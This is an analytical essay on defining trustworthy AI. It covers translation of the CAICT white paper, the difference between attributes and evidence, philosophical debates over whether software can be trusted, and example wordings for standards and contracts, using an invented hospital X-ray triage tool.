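# Defining the trustworthiness of AI systems by their attributes: safety, reliability, explainability and accountability

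## What the definition says and where it came from

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that people have good reason to depend on. Many of their documents define it by the system's characteristics rather than by how users feel about it. For example, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from CAICT and JD Explore Academy, says that trustworthiness reflects how trustworthy an AI system is in attributes such as safety, reliability, explainability and accountability. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) phrases three of these as questions: does the system do the right thing (reliability), does it do no harm (safety), and who or what is responsible for its outcome (accountability)? Explainability concerns whether people can understand how the system arrived at an output.

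### A definition written with testing in mind

CAICT, in full the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank that answers to the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It released the white paper in July 2021 with JD Explore Academy, which belongs to the e-commerce company JD. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation the following month. The white paper has no legal force, but companies had a reason to read it closely because CAICT often represents the ministry's position, as Matt Sheehan pointed out in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021).

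By then, many sets of AI principles existed. The G20 countries had adopted one in 2019, and a survey of ethics guidelines covered 84 documents. CAICT and JD Explore Academy were worried about how to turn abstract principles into products. The hazards they listed included insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions that stem from data, according to He Wei's *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). In a later slide deck, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), CAICT's Wang Yuntao said that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems and that some scholars suspect companies of publishing principles as "moral whitewashing".

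Attributes are useful here because engineers can act on them. Wang's version of the framework, for example, divides clear responsibilities into tasks such as designing a responsibility mechanism, improving the system's logs and setting up a way to compensate people. CAICT also had a practical stake in the definition. In April 2021, three months before the white paper, it opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited Chinese companies to submit products. Testers need a definition that describes properties of the product, which is a decent reason to define trustworthiness by attributes. It also calls for some caution, because whoever runs the tests will be tempted to favour the attributes that can be tested. Sheehan expected the first evaluations to be crude because many of the concepts were hard to define precisely.

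CAICT and JD Explore Academy credit the idea to the Chinese computer scientist He Jifeng, who proposed in 2017 that AI technology should itself have trustworthy qualities. On this view, a company can make its system trustworthy only by changing the system, not by persuading people to trust it. The idea is also found outside China. Sheehan found that the white paper's framework matched one from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and was close to the OECD's.

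### One English word for two Chinese ones

In CSET's English translation, the definition seems circular because it says that "trustworthiness" reflects "trustworthiness". The most likely cause is the translation. Chinese technical prose has two close words, *kexin* (可信) and *kexinlai* (可信赖), and "trustworthy" is a natural English choice for either. The white paper's Chinese title has *kexin*, according to CSET's list of its translations (2023). A later report on large models, SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), uses both words and gives *kexinlai* for "trustworthiness" in the title of an international standards document. If the original sentence explained *kexin* as a degree of *kexinlai*, it would mean roughly that the label reflects how far one can depend on the thing, and it would become circular once both words were translated as "trustworthiness". This explanation is only probable,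 since a report from 2023 is indirect evidence about a sentence from 2021.

Other English translations use "credibility" where CSET repeats itself, and they call the listed items "internal attributes". Both choices shift the meaning. "Credibility" introduces belief and the question of what would justify it. "Internal" places the attributes inside the system, which suits reliability much better than accountability. The question about accountability in *AI and Ethics* (2021) is whether there are identified people and entities who answer for the system's outcomes, and inspecting the software won't reveal who they are. Anyone using the definition in a policy or contract would do better to spell out what they mean than to rely on either word.

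The first attribute on the list, safety, is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. CSET translates the title of one Chinese paper containing *anquan* as "Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper", but summarises it as a paper on "security and safety standards". *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese review that cites the CAICT paper, translates the noun as "Security" and defines it as resistance to illegitimate manipulation and attack.

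Engineers who write in English usually distinguish safety from security. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and security as the degree to which a system protects information so that people and other systems get only the access they are authorised to have. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to flag urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads them first. It would be a safety failure if the tool left a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue, and a security failure if an outsider could copy or alter the images, though altered images may well lead to a safety failure too. Different specialists look for these faults, using different methods, so a hospital that asks for proof of *anquan*, which can mean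 either safety or security, could receive a report on hacking that doesn't cover missed emergencies.

### Having an attribute and having evidence for it

The phrase "how trustworthy the system is in its attributes" would be ambiguous even in a perfect translation. It can mean the degree to which the system has those attributes, or the degree to which evidence justifies believing that it has them.

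In an invented example, two suppliers each offer the hospital an X-ray tool that would catch 95 of every 100 urgent cases over years of use there. The first supplier has tested its tool on 2,000 urgent X-rays from similar hospitals, and the tool caught 1,900. The second has tested its tool on 40, and it caught 38. Both suppliers can truthfully advertise a rate of 95 per cent. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well, runs from about 94 to 96 per cent for the first tool and from about 83 to 99 per cent for the second. The tools are equally trustworthy on this point if trustworthiness means having the attributes, but the first is much more trustworthy if it means justified belief that a tool has them.

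The tool's performance and the evidence for it can also change separately. If the hospital replaces its scanners and the images come out slightly different, the tool may start to miss cases, even though its earlier test results still look just as good. An independent group that repeats the test and confirms the result gives people more reason to believe in the tool without changing the tool itself.

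A sensible definition would keep both meanings, the attributes themselves and the evidence for them, and name them separately. Trustworthiness would be what makes a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone has checked, and credibility would be the degree to which the evidence justifies believing that the system has a claimed attribute. There is a fair argument for including evidence, because a buyer sees only test results and records, and a definition that ignores them gives the buyer nothing to act on. The argument for the attributes seems stronger, because evidence has to be evidence of something, and a lung problem that the tool misses harms the patient whatever the records show. Without separate names, a reader of the sentence "the tool is trustworthy" can't tell whether its author is vouching for the tool's attributes or for the evidence.

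### The engineering ancestry

Engineers met this ambiguity well before anyone wrote about trustworthy AI. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) begins its short history with a 1977 US Federal Aviation Administration panel on certifying aircraft as airworthy, then turns to work on the dependability of computers. In the best-known definition from that work, Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr (2004) described dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, which means there must be reasons for the trust. They added an alternative definition, the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, because they wanted a criterion for deciding whether a service is dependable. This second definition concerns how the system behaves,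 so a system could meet it even if nobody had ever examined it. The two meanings in the Chinese definition therefore have a precedent, although the dependability engineers wrote both of them down.

Microsoft brought the word "trustworthy" to a wider public in computing. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent the company's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", and an internal white paper behind it named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as the pillars. According to Wing, Microsoft meant the first three to give customers good reason to trust its software. Business integrity describes the company instead. Wing also explains why the older vocabulary fits AI less well. Engineers could treat traditional computing systems as mostly deterministic, whereas AI systems work with probabilities. The supplier of the X-ray tool therefore cannot sensibly promise that it will flag every urgent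 image, and can only say how often it does, on which patients, and how certain that figure is.

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Ability to meet" concerns the system, while "in a verifiable way" concerns evidence. A claim can be verifiable even if nobody has verified it yet, so on a strict reading the supplier with 40 test cases has a trustworthy tool as long as a proper test is possible and the tool would pass it.

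"Expectations" is the weaker word of the two. In the same document, stakeholders include anyone who affects a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. The hospital's manager may expect shorter queues while the patient expects that no emergency will wait, and a supplier who has taught everyone to expect little can meet their expectations with a poor product. ISO/IEC addresses this in its own definition of verification, which is confirmation, with objective evidence, that "specified requirements" have been fulfilled. Somebody therefore has to turn expectations into requirements before any checking can start. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes a definition from US security engineering that starts from requirements directly. It defines a trustworthy system as one worthy of being trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements apply to it. This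 is the safer model for someone drafting a definition, although they must then write the requirements, which is most of the work.

ISO/IEC also note that different characteristics apply in different settings, and give a dozen examples, including reliability and usability. Li and colleagues counted 21 attributes across 34 reviews. The four attributes in the Chinese definition are therefore a selection, as the phrase "such as" indicates.

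### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of the remaining confusion comes from the word "trust". Suppose you borrow a neighbour's ladder to clear a gutter. Its trustworthiness for this job depends on its rungs and joints, whether or not anyone inspects them. Its perceived trustworthiness is your judgement of it, which is wrong if fresh paint makes the ladder look sound but hides rot. Trust is your willingness to depend on the ladder although you know that ladders sometimes fail. Reliance is climbing it, which you might do without trust if water is coming through the ceiling and there is no other ladder. You might also trust the ladder completely and leave it in the shed. A testing laboratory's sticker gives the ladder credibility without making its rungs stronger.

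According to *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), users learn about a system's attributes only through cues, which they judge in different ways, and both steps add noise. A confident tone or a tidy interface can make a system seem more trustworthy without lowering its error rate.

*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024), citing earlier work, notes that AI research often fails to keep the terms apart. For example, Mayer and colleagues explain trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* treats their model as an account of *perceived* trustworthiness, meaning how far the person doing the trusting believes the other party has these qualities. Mattioli and colleagues, drawing on the literature about trust, list the same qualities as trustworthiness itself. The difference affects what data can show. If a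 survey finds that radiologists consider an X-ray tool able and honest, it has measured their perception, and a supplier would be wrong to present it as proof of the tool's ability.

The wording of standards can also blur the distinction between trust and perceived trustworthiness. ISO/IEC define trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder "has confidence" that a system will behave as intended. This confidence is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to take a risk. A radiologist may feel fairly confident in an AI tool and still refuse to let it decide which patients wait.

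*AI and Ethics* handles the distinction more carefully, comparing trustworthiness and trust for each principle. For transparency and explainability, the entry on trustworthiness covers whether the system's data, models, design and code are open to inspection and understandable. The entry on trust covers whether a person believes that they can understand them, or that they can leave this to a trustworthy third party or to society's regulators. Most people rely on others in this way when they use a lift, because they have never seen its inspection report and would not know how to read one.

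Reliance differs from all of these because it can continue after trust is lost. If the hospital sorts its whole reading list by the tool's flags, a radiologist who thinks the tool is useless still reads the X-rays in that order.

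## Deciding what is called trustworthy: the system, the people behind it or the user's attitude

Whether an X-ray tool is trustworthy depends on whether the word describes the tool itself, the company and hospital behind it, or the radiologists' attitude towards it. Someone testing the tool has to run it on X-rays and count the emergencies it misses. Someone judging the company would look at its records and at how it has treated earlier customers. A questionnaire would be enough to measure the radiologists' attitude.

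### Why users' trust makes a poor definition

If a standard called a tool trustworthy whenever its users trusted it, a supplier could meet the standard by persuading users, which is cheaper than improving the tool. Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's radiologists say they would depend on an X-ray tool. The supplier then gives it a calmer screen, changes "possible" to "detected" in its messages and sends a likeable trainer, and the figure rises to 85 per cent. The tool would count as more trustworthy, even though it misses the same emergencies as before.

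If being trustworthy simply means being trusted, nobody can say that people trust a tool that doesn't deserve it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill on two common mistakes, trusting deceivers and refusing to trust those who deserve it. Neither is possible under this definition. A critic who found that the tool had missed a string of collapsed lungs could predict that the radiologists would stop trusting it, but could not say that they had been wrong to trust it.

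People also disagree about whether the same tool is trustworthy. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, give the example of a diagnostic tool that a doctor considers trustworthy and a patient doesn't. Defining trustworthiness by attitude would mean choosing between them or calling the tool both trustworthy and untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, draw a grammatical distinction that helps here. Trust is a relation that requires someone to do the trusting, whereas a thing can be trustworthy without reference to anyone in particular.

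A defender of the attitude view could count only the trust of well-informed users. This improves the view, but those users would presumably need to know how often the tool misses emergencies, in which patients, and who answers for it. Trustworthiness would then depend on those facts rather than on the users' attitude, so a standard might as well state them directly. According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh goes further and holds that people can have a "virtual" or "quasi" trust in machines that appear to them as social others, whatever the machines are really like. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. A hospital can't buy equipment on that basis, though Coeckelbergh may well be right about how users think.

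Users' attitudes still matter, because people may refuse to use a good tool that they don't trust. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2024), worry about this with AI systems that diagnose some cancers better than doctors do. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust. Of these, 108 discuss it in connection with transparency and explainability, often assuming that explanations build trust. But Duenser and Douglas warn that developers could use explanations to steer users towards a preferred belief. If trustworthiness were defined by users' attitudes, a misleading explanation that won users over would count in the system's favour.

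### The objection that software cannot be trustworthy

If "trustworthy" describes whatever deserves trust, the system seems the obvious candidate. Several philosophers argue, however, that calling a system trustworthy is a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is.

The distinction between trust and mere reliance comes from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an essay about trust between people. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profits and on other people's fear of the security guards, without relying on anyone's goodwill. Similarly, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he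 would not have let them down, because they had been counting on his habits and not his goodwill.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). In a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), he called the idea behind the guidelines "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also made a political argument, which does not depend on that claim, that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy corporation or government behave unethically more effectively.

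Ryan gives the fullest version of the objection. To trust someone to do something, you have to be confident that they will do it, believe they are competent, and be vulnerable if they fail. Ryan accepts that people can meet these conditions with an AI system. But trust can also be betrayed, and it depends on why the other party acts. On the "affective" account of trust, they act out of goodwill towards you. On the "normative" account, they act because they ought to, and you can blame them if they don't. Ryan argues that AI fails on both accounts, because it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility. The remaining "rational" account treats trust as a prediction based on past behaviour, which Ryan regards as only reliance. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour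 and rely on it, but it would be strange to call him trustworthy.

In *No One Should Trust AI*, Bryson (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises, and she does not consider software a peer. She adds that people should not need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that others can find out how likely it is to do its task and which humans to hold accountable when it causes damage.

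Zanotti and colleagues set the reasoning out as a short argument about motives and obligations. With the test of betrayal written in, it runs:

1. Something can be trustworthy only if people can trust it, as opposed to merely relying on it.
2. People can trust only what could betray them, and betrayal requires goodwill or obligations.
3. AI systems have neither goodwill nor obligations.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

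As Zanotti and colleagues note, on this view the word "trustworthy" doesn't apply to AI at all, so a hospital that turned down the X-ray tool as "untrustworthy" would be making the same mistake as the supplier that called it trustworthy in its brochure.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about goodwill and obligations seems to hold for the X-ray tool. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, observes that an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Zanotti and colleagues accept this for current systems, even though they defend the term "trustworthy AI". Kelp and Simion disagree, as they think a system has obligations of a sort because it has a function. Their proposal belongs with the question of what the system is trusted to do.

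The premise is less secure for general-purpose assistants. In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have commitments. However, it ties honesty to trust and allows talk of honesty for AI systems that people treat as proper targets of trust. Its example is a proposal by Askell and colleagues for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Treating a system this way doesn't settle whether it has commitments, but someone defining trustworthiness for an assistant can't assume it has none, as they might for an X-ray tool.

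The premise about betrayal is the weakest, and Baier did not hold it. She wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later philosophers for dropping "let down", and gives good counterexamples to the premise. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, the defender misses the ball, and the goalkeeper feels let down. You trust a stranger to tell you the time, and the stranger gets it wrong. Neither the defender nor the stranger has betrayed anyone, because betrayal requires a commitment to be loyal.

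The missing term matters for one of Ryan's examples. Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when he has to get his wife to hospital. In Ryan's summary, Tavani feels "let down" by the robot, yet says that it only disappointed him because it could not have done otherwise. Baier's sentence distinguishes being let down from being disappointed, so if Tavani really was let down, the example supports Ryan's case less than it appears to.

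Even so, this doesn't extend to software. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* goes on to define trust as making yourself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise, and an X-ray tool probably doesn't take part in an enterprise the way a defender does.

Kelp and Simion try to explain the contrast between betrayal and disappointment without appealing to goodwill. They use Katherine Hawley's example of John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow and may be disappointed if he doesn't, but he has no obligation to. If the difference lies between predicting that someone will do something and holding that they ought to, then AI may qualify, since people can say what a tool ought to do. The hospital both predicts that the X-ray tool will flag collapsed lungs and holds that it ought to, because that is the tool's purpose.

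This reply shows that a tool can fall short of a standard, which is all a technical definition needs, but it doesn't show that the tool owes anybody anything. A lift cable ought to hold too, and when it snaps, people blame whoever made or inspected it.

Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one, which hasn't passed a safety test in years, and anyone whose theory rules this out has to explain why everyone talks that way. Zanotti and colleagues are more careful about such evidence. In everyday conversation, English speakers use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, so they can say that they trust a bathroom scale and rely on a cardiologist. A listener therefore can't tell from the sentence "I trust my car" which of the philosophers' two concepts the speaker has in mind.

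The remaining premise is that something can be trustworthy only if people can trust it in the strong sense. But a standard can define its own terms. If it uses "trust" to mean only a willingness to depend, as with the borrowed ladder, the objection about goodwill concerns a different concept. Engineers had been calling computer services justifiably trusted for years without attributing motives to them.

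Even if a glossary defines "trustworthy", though, readers will still take the word in its ordinary sense. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) suggests that talk of trustworthy AI adds to a pervasive habit of describing AI as if it were human. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns that people may assign responsibility to systems that cannot bear it. Ryan shares that fear and gives the example of a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. These objections concern the word's effect on readers, and they are stronger than the charge that the term is nonsense. A drafter can at least partly address them by naming the people who are accountable for the system.

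### What "trustworthy" could add to "reliable"

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the individuals in them. Anyone who wants to call AI systems trustworthy needs to explain what the word adds to "reliable".

Some accounts treat trust as purely epistemic, meaning that it depends only on what people have reason to believe about a system's performance. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Andrea Ferrario and colleagues think that trust in a medical AI system develops in two steps. The physician first relies on the system while gathering information about how well it works, and later relies on it without gathering more. This second kind of reliance is trust, and it becomes "reflective" trust when the physician also believes that stopping was justified. For example, a hypothetical radiologist might spend three months looking within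 the hour at every image that the tool left unflagged, find very few missed emergencies, and give up the extra check. Calling the tool trustworthy would then mean that its record justifies giving up the check.

This account deserves more credit than philosophers usually give it, because it links the word to a decision that hospitals have to make. But it has an awkward consequence for medical schools that want to teach "calibrated trust" in AI output. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) adopts Ferrario's definition and concludes that if trust is reliance with the checking relaxed, such a course teaches doctors to relax the checks it is supposed to encourage. The danger is that a radiologist who stopped looking at unflagged images in March won't notice in June that new scanners have made the tool less accurate.

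Zanotti and colleagues also object that whether reliance without monitoring counts as trust depends on which theory of trust one starts with, so the debate becomes a clash of intuitions. They add that a purely epistemic account has no room for fairness or respect for people's autonomy.

They therefore begin by asking what the term is for. The European guidelines base trustworthy AI on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Seven practical requirements follow from these, and only one, "technical robustness and safety", covers accuracy and resistance to attack. They conclude that the term is meant to make people consider more than performance. In their example, software that detects skin cancer can match or outperform doctors in tests and still do much worse on dark skin, provide no usable explanation of its reasoning and leave it unclear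 who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

To answer the charge of nonsense, Zanotti and colleagues separate trust between humans from trust in AI. Both kinds require reliability and something ethical beyond it, and both offer the person who trusts some assurance when they are vulnerable. For a person, the ethical part is goodwill or moral obligation, while for an AI system it is features such as fairness and transparency. They answer the possible objection that this logic would soon give us special concepts of trust for lifts and thermostats by arguing that AI systems take on high-stakes decisions, act with considerable autonomy and often work in ways nobody can inspect, which makes their behaviour uncertain in something like the way human behaviour is. They also mention an easier option, which is to treat "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor so that nobody has to claim it is literally true.

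The defence succeeds against the charge of nonsense but is less convincing on why the word has to be "trustworthy", since "reliable" could be stretched to cover ethics. Zanotti and colleagues reply that this might turn moral questions into design constraints for engineers to manage, and that reliance cannot capture risk and vulnerability. But a list of fairness and transparency features can turn into design constraints under either name, and people rely on seat belts because they are vulnerable. A hospital that prefers Ryan's "reliable" loses little if it lists fairness and the rest separately, but it loses a great deal if it drops them as well.

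### Trust in the people behind the system

Between people, the assurance that Zanotti and colleagues want comes from an obligation that the other person may honour or break. An X-ray tool can't promise to treat patients fairly, but its supplier can promise that it will, and the hospital can promise to check.

Users rely on the technology and trust its supplier, which Duenser and Douglas call the "duality of trust". People can rely on the technology without trusting the supplier, as when someone dislikes a company's values but uses its product because it works or their employer insists on it. Trust in a supplier can also lead to trust in its technology through "trust transfer", in which people who know little about an AI system extend to it the trust they have in a familiar brand. Ryan makes the same division using the auction site eBay, where buyers rely on the website and its recommendation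 algorithms and trust the company to protect them from swindlers. The European guidelines list the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider social and technical system as things to be trusted, and Ryan disagrees only about the technology.

The institutional view has a strong precedent. Bryson points out that societies have long held banks and governments to account, although the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than any software. A record of who did what and why makes this possible. But her conclusion that we can do without trust in AI goes too far, because a patient with a collapsed lung cannot read the supplier's logs or rerun its tests, and has to trust somebody who can.

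Hanhart and Zohar treat developers, regulators and hospitals as proper objects of trust because they have commitments. They treat the output for a single patient as something to rely on, and only as far as the clinician has reason to. Good grounds for trusting the institutions don't establish that the tool has read a particular X-ray correctly. Adoption by many hospitals may not show that a tool works well in general, either. Hanhart and Zohar recount that the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers tested it. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the sick from the rest.

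According to Kelp and Simion, Fei Song proposes judging people and software together as a network. On her view, we should trust a network if its members who are capable of goodwill are trustworthy and its other parts are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part meets her conditions. In the hospital, for instance, an honest supplier might train its tool on adults because adult images were easiest to obtain, and an honest manager might then use it for children because nobody had said not to. Someone therefore has to examine the network's results as well as the people and software in it.

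The views differ in what they take "trustworthy" to add:

| View | What can be trustworthy | What the word adds to "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust needs goodwill or obligation (Ryan) | People and organisations | They act for the right reasons, and others can blame them if they don't |
| Accountability replaces trust in software (Bryson) | Institutions and people | Records and liability that let others hold them to account |
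| Trust is reliance with less checking (Ferrario and colleagues) | The system | Its record justifies checking it less |
| Trust in AI is a notion of its own (Zanotti and colleagues) | The system | Fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy |
| Trust is partly in the supplier (Duenser and Douglas) | The system together with the people around it | Confidence in those who make, sell and use it |
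| Trustworthy means that users trust it | Whatever users happen to trust | Nothing about the system, only that people are willing to depend on it |

### Wording a standard, a contract and a law

The wordings below, including their numbers, are invented examples of how the choice could be written down for the X-ray tool. The duties placed on people follow Bryson, who wants developers to log their work, document their testing, monitor the software in use, and be liable unless they can prove due diligence.

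| What the word describes | Standard | Procurement contract | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | "A trustworthy tool flags at least 95% of urgent X-rays in each listed patient group." | "The tool shall flag at least 95% of urgent X-rays at this hospital, measured every quarter." | "No one may sell a tool that fails the tests in the annex." |
| The people behind it | "A trustworthy supplier logs its code, data and tests, and monitors its tool in use." | "The supplier shall report each missed emergency within five days and name a director who answers for it." | "The supplier is liable for harm from its tool unless it proves due diligence." |
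| The users' attitude | "A trustworthy tool is one on which 80% of trained users say they would depend." | "The tool shall score at least 4 out of 5 in a survey of radiologists after six months." | "A supplier may use the label 'trustworthy' if most of the public has confidence in the tool." |

Metzinger's political argument applies to the wordings about the system. A hospital could buy an excellent tool and use it to justify dismissing half its radiologists, so that flagged patients wait as long as before, and the tool would still meet the standard. Under the contract, a supplier that learned of a fault in January could keep quiet until the March measurement. The law would stop bad tools from going on sale, but it would not cover a supplier that neglected its tool afterwards, and it would not identify anyone an injured patient could claim against.

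Wordings that apply "trustworthy" to the people behind an AI system would accept an honest supplier with a poor tool. Suppose the company documents everything, reports every miss on time and sells a tool that catches only 80 of every 100 urgent cases. It has met the standard and kept to the contract. If it can also prove due diligence, the injured patient receives nothing under the law. A stricter law could remove that defence and compensate the patient, but only after the harm. Because everyone involved acted in good faith, none of these wordings would reliably identify the children whose X-rays the tool reads badly.

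Defining trustworthiness by users' attitude leaves out whatever users can't see. If the tool leaves a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue and the patient goes to another hospital, the radiologists may never hear of it and the scores they give it won't change. The patients don't get a questionnaire. A supplier could also earn the legal label through advertising, while a better tool with an ugly screen would fail the survey.

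For most drafters the best choice is to apply "trustworthy" to the system for a stated job and to put the duties of the people behind it in separate clauses. The Chinese definition already mixes the two, since accountability is mostly about people. The hospital's contract would then include both the 95 per cent and the five-day report, because neither can replace the other. The survey can stay as well, as long as someone finds out what the radiologists have noticed when the score is low, and the supplier remains subject to the quarterly count when it is high.

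## Stating what the system is trusted to do, by whom and under what conditions

The claim "this X-ray tool is trustworthy" is incomplete unless we specify what the tool is trusted to do and for which patients. A tool that finds collapsed lungs in adults may miss them in babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. For example, you might trust a friend to look after your children but not to repair your boiler.

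A system can be trustworthy without anyone trusting it, but only for a particular task, with the people and conditions that task involves. "Trustworthy for whom" therefore refers to the people whose work or health depends on the system, not those who happen to trust it. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that no single attribute is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthiness, and that combinations of attributes justify reliance in a given setting. *Building Trustworthy AI in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, a policy brief by 21c Consultancy from an EU-funded project, also stresses context-specific definitions. The statement "this system is trustworthy" omits what is usually called the context of use, meaning the task, users, setting and conditions to which the claim applies.

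Once the context is clear, someone still has to decide what the system must do in it. Philosophers have tried to derive this from commitments, functions and written contracts.

### Keeping commitments

The philosopher Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, regardless of motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she holds that trust differs from mere reliance because the trusted person has a commitment, whether or not they have goodwill. Under this definition, a lack of goodwill doesn't rule out calling software trustworthy, but software doesn't make commitments either.

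Hawley (2019) points out in *How to be trustworthy* that even well-meaning people can fail by taking on too many commitments. A supplier makes this mistake if it tests its X-ray tool only on adults but sells it for "all chest X-rays", even before anyone uses the tool on a child. Commitments can also be implicit. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a best friend who never promised to support you in a crisis but would still betray you by not turning up. Similarly, a company that sells a tool for emergencies has arguably committed itself to covering the common ones, even if the contract doesn't list them.

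Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion object to the obvious view that an AI system's commitments come from its designers' plan, because a plan can be bad. Suppose the designers of a cancer detector never meant it to recognise the simplest kind of tumour. The detector does everything its design requires, yet it is plainly less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours. Hawley could answer that roles bring commitments, so anything sold as a cancer detector must find simple tumours. Kelp and Simion reply that only individual products have design plans, not cancer detectors in general, so the extra commitment has no source. This reply seems hasty, because doctors, buyers and regulators can settle what they expect of a cancer detector without designing one.

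Their other objection is harder to answer. If trustworthiness only means having no unfulfilled commitments, a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere is fully trustworthy. Hawley accepts that turning down commitments has downsides for other people, but on her account it doesn't make anyone untrustworthy. A supplier could exploit this by describing its X-ray tool as "for information only" in the terms of use, so it shouldn't write the list of commitments alone.

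### From function to obligation to attribute

Kelp and Simion, who summarise their own account in *Trustworthy AI*, start from what a thing is for. The reasoning has four steps:

1. **Function.** An artefact has a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions. It may also have an "etiological" function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, people benefited, and this helps to explain why there are still knives.
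2. **Norm.** A function sets a standard for working properly, which is to work in a way that reliably achieves the function in normal conditions. If the design conflicts with the history of success, the history wins. The cancer detector that ignores simple tumours therefore falls short, whatever its designers intended.
3. **Obligation.** The system ought to meet this standard. The stronger its disposition to do so, the more trustworthy it is for that task, and people can call it trustworthy outright once it passes a threshold that depends on the context.
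4. **Attribute.** Safety, explainability and the rest belong on the list when the system needs them to meet its obligations.

The last step explains why the right list of attributes varies. Kelp and Simion think that a system for scoring creditworthiness must be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know what to change. They think a diagnostic system need not be very explainable to patients, who would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much was explained. Ferrario considers detailed explanations critical for medical AI in intensive care and much less important for a spam filter. The two judgements of medical AI are compatible because they concern different audiences, and a clinician can use an explanation that a patient can't.

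Whether a system needs to be safe also depends on what it is for. An X-ray sorting tool that leaves a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue fails at its purpose, so its function requires safety, whereas a chess program can be a trustworthy opponent without any safety features. Accountability is harder to derive from a tool's function, because the way it sorts X-rays doesn't determine which manager should answer for it. The people who run the hospital have to set that requirement.

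Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, disputes Kelp and Simion's inference from function to obligation. In Choi's example, a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and she survives thanks to her skill at it. She has been given a purpose and has a history of success, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi then considers two ways to repair the inference. If a navigation system had a positive attitude towards navigating well, it would be rational for it to do so, but that is not the same as being obliged to. If it were obliged to preserve itself, that obligation would need an explanation, and answering that its designers made it to benefit people would assume what Kelp and Simion need to prove, that a design creates an obligation.

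Choi's objection seems right about moral obligation. A standard can use the weaker sense of "ought" that applies to a lift cable. But a system can do everything it ought to in that sense and still cause great harm.

### Writing the commitments as contracts

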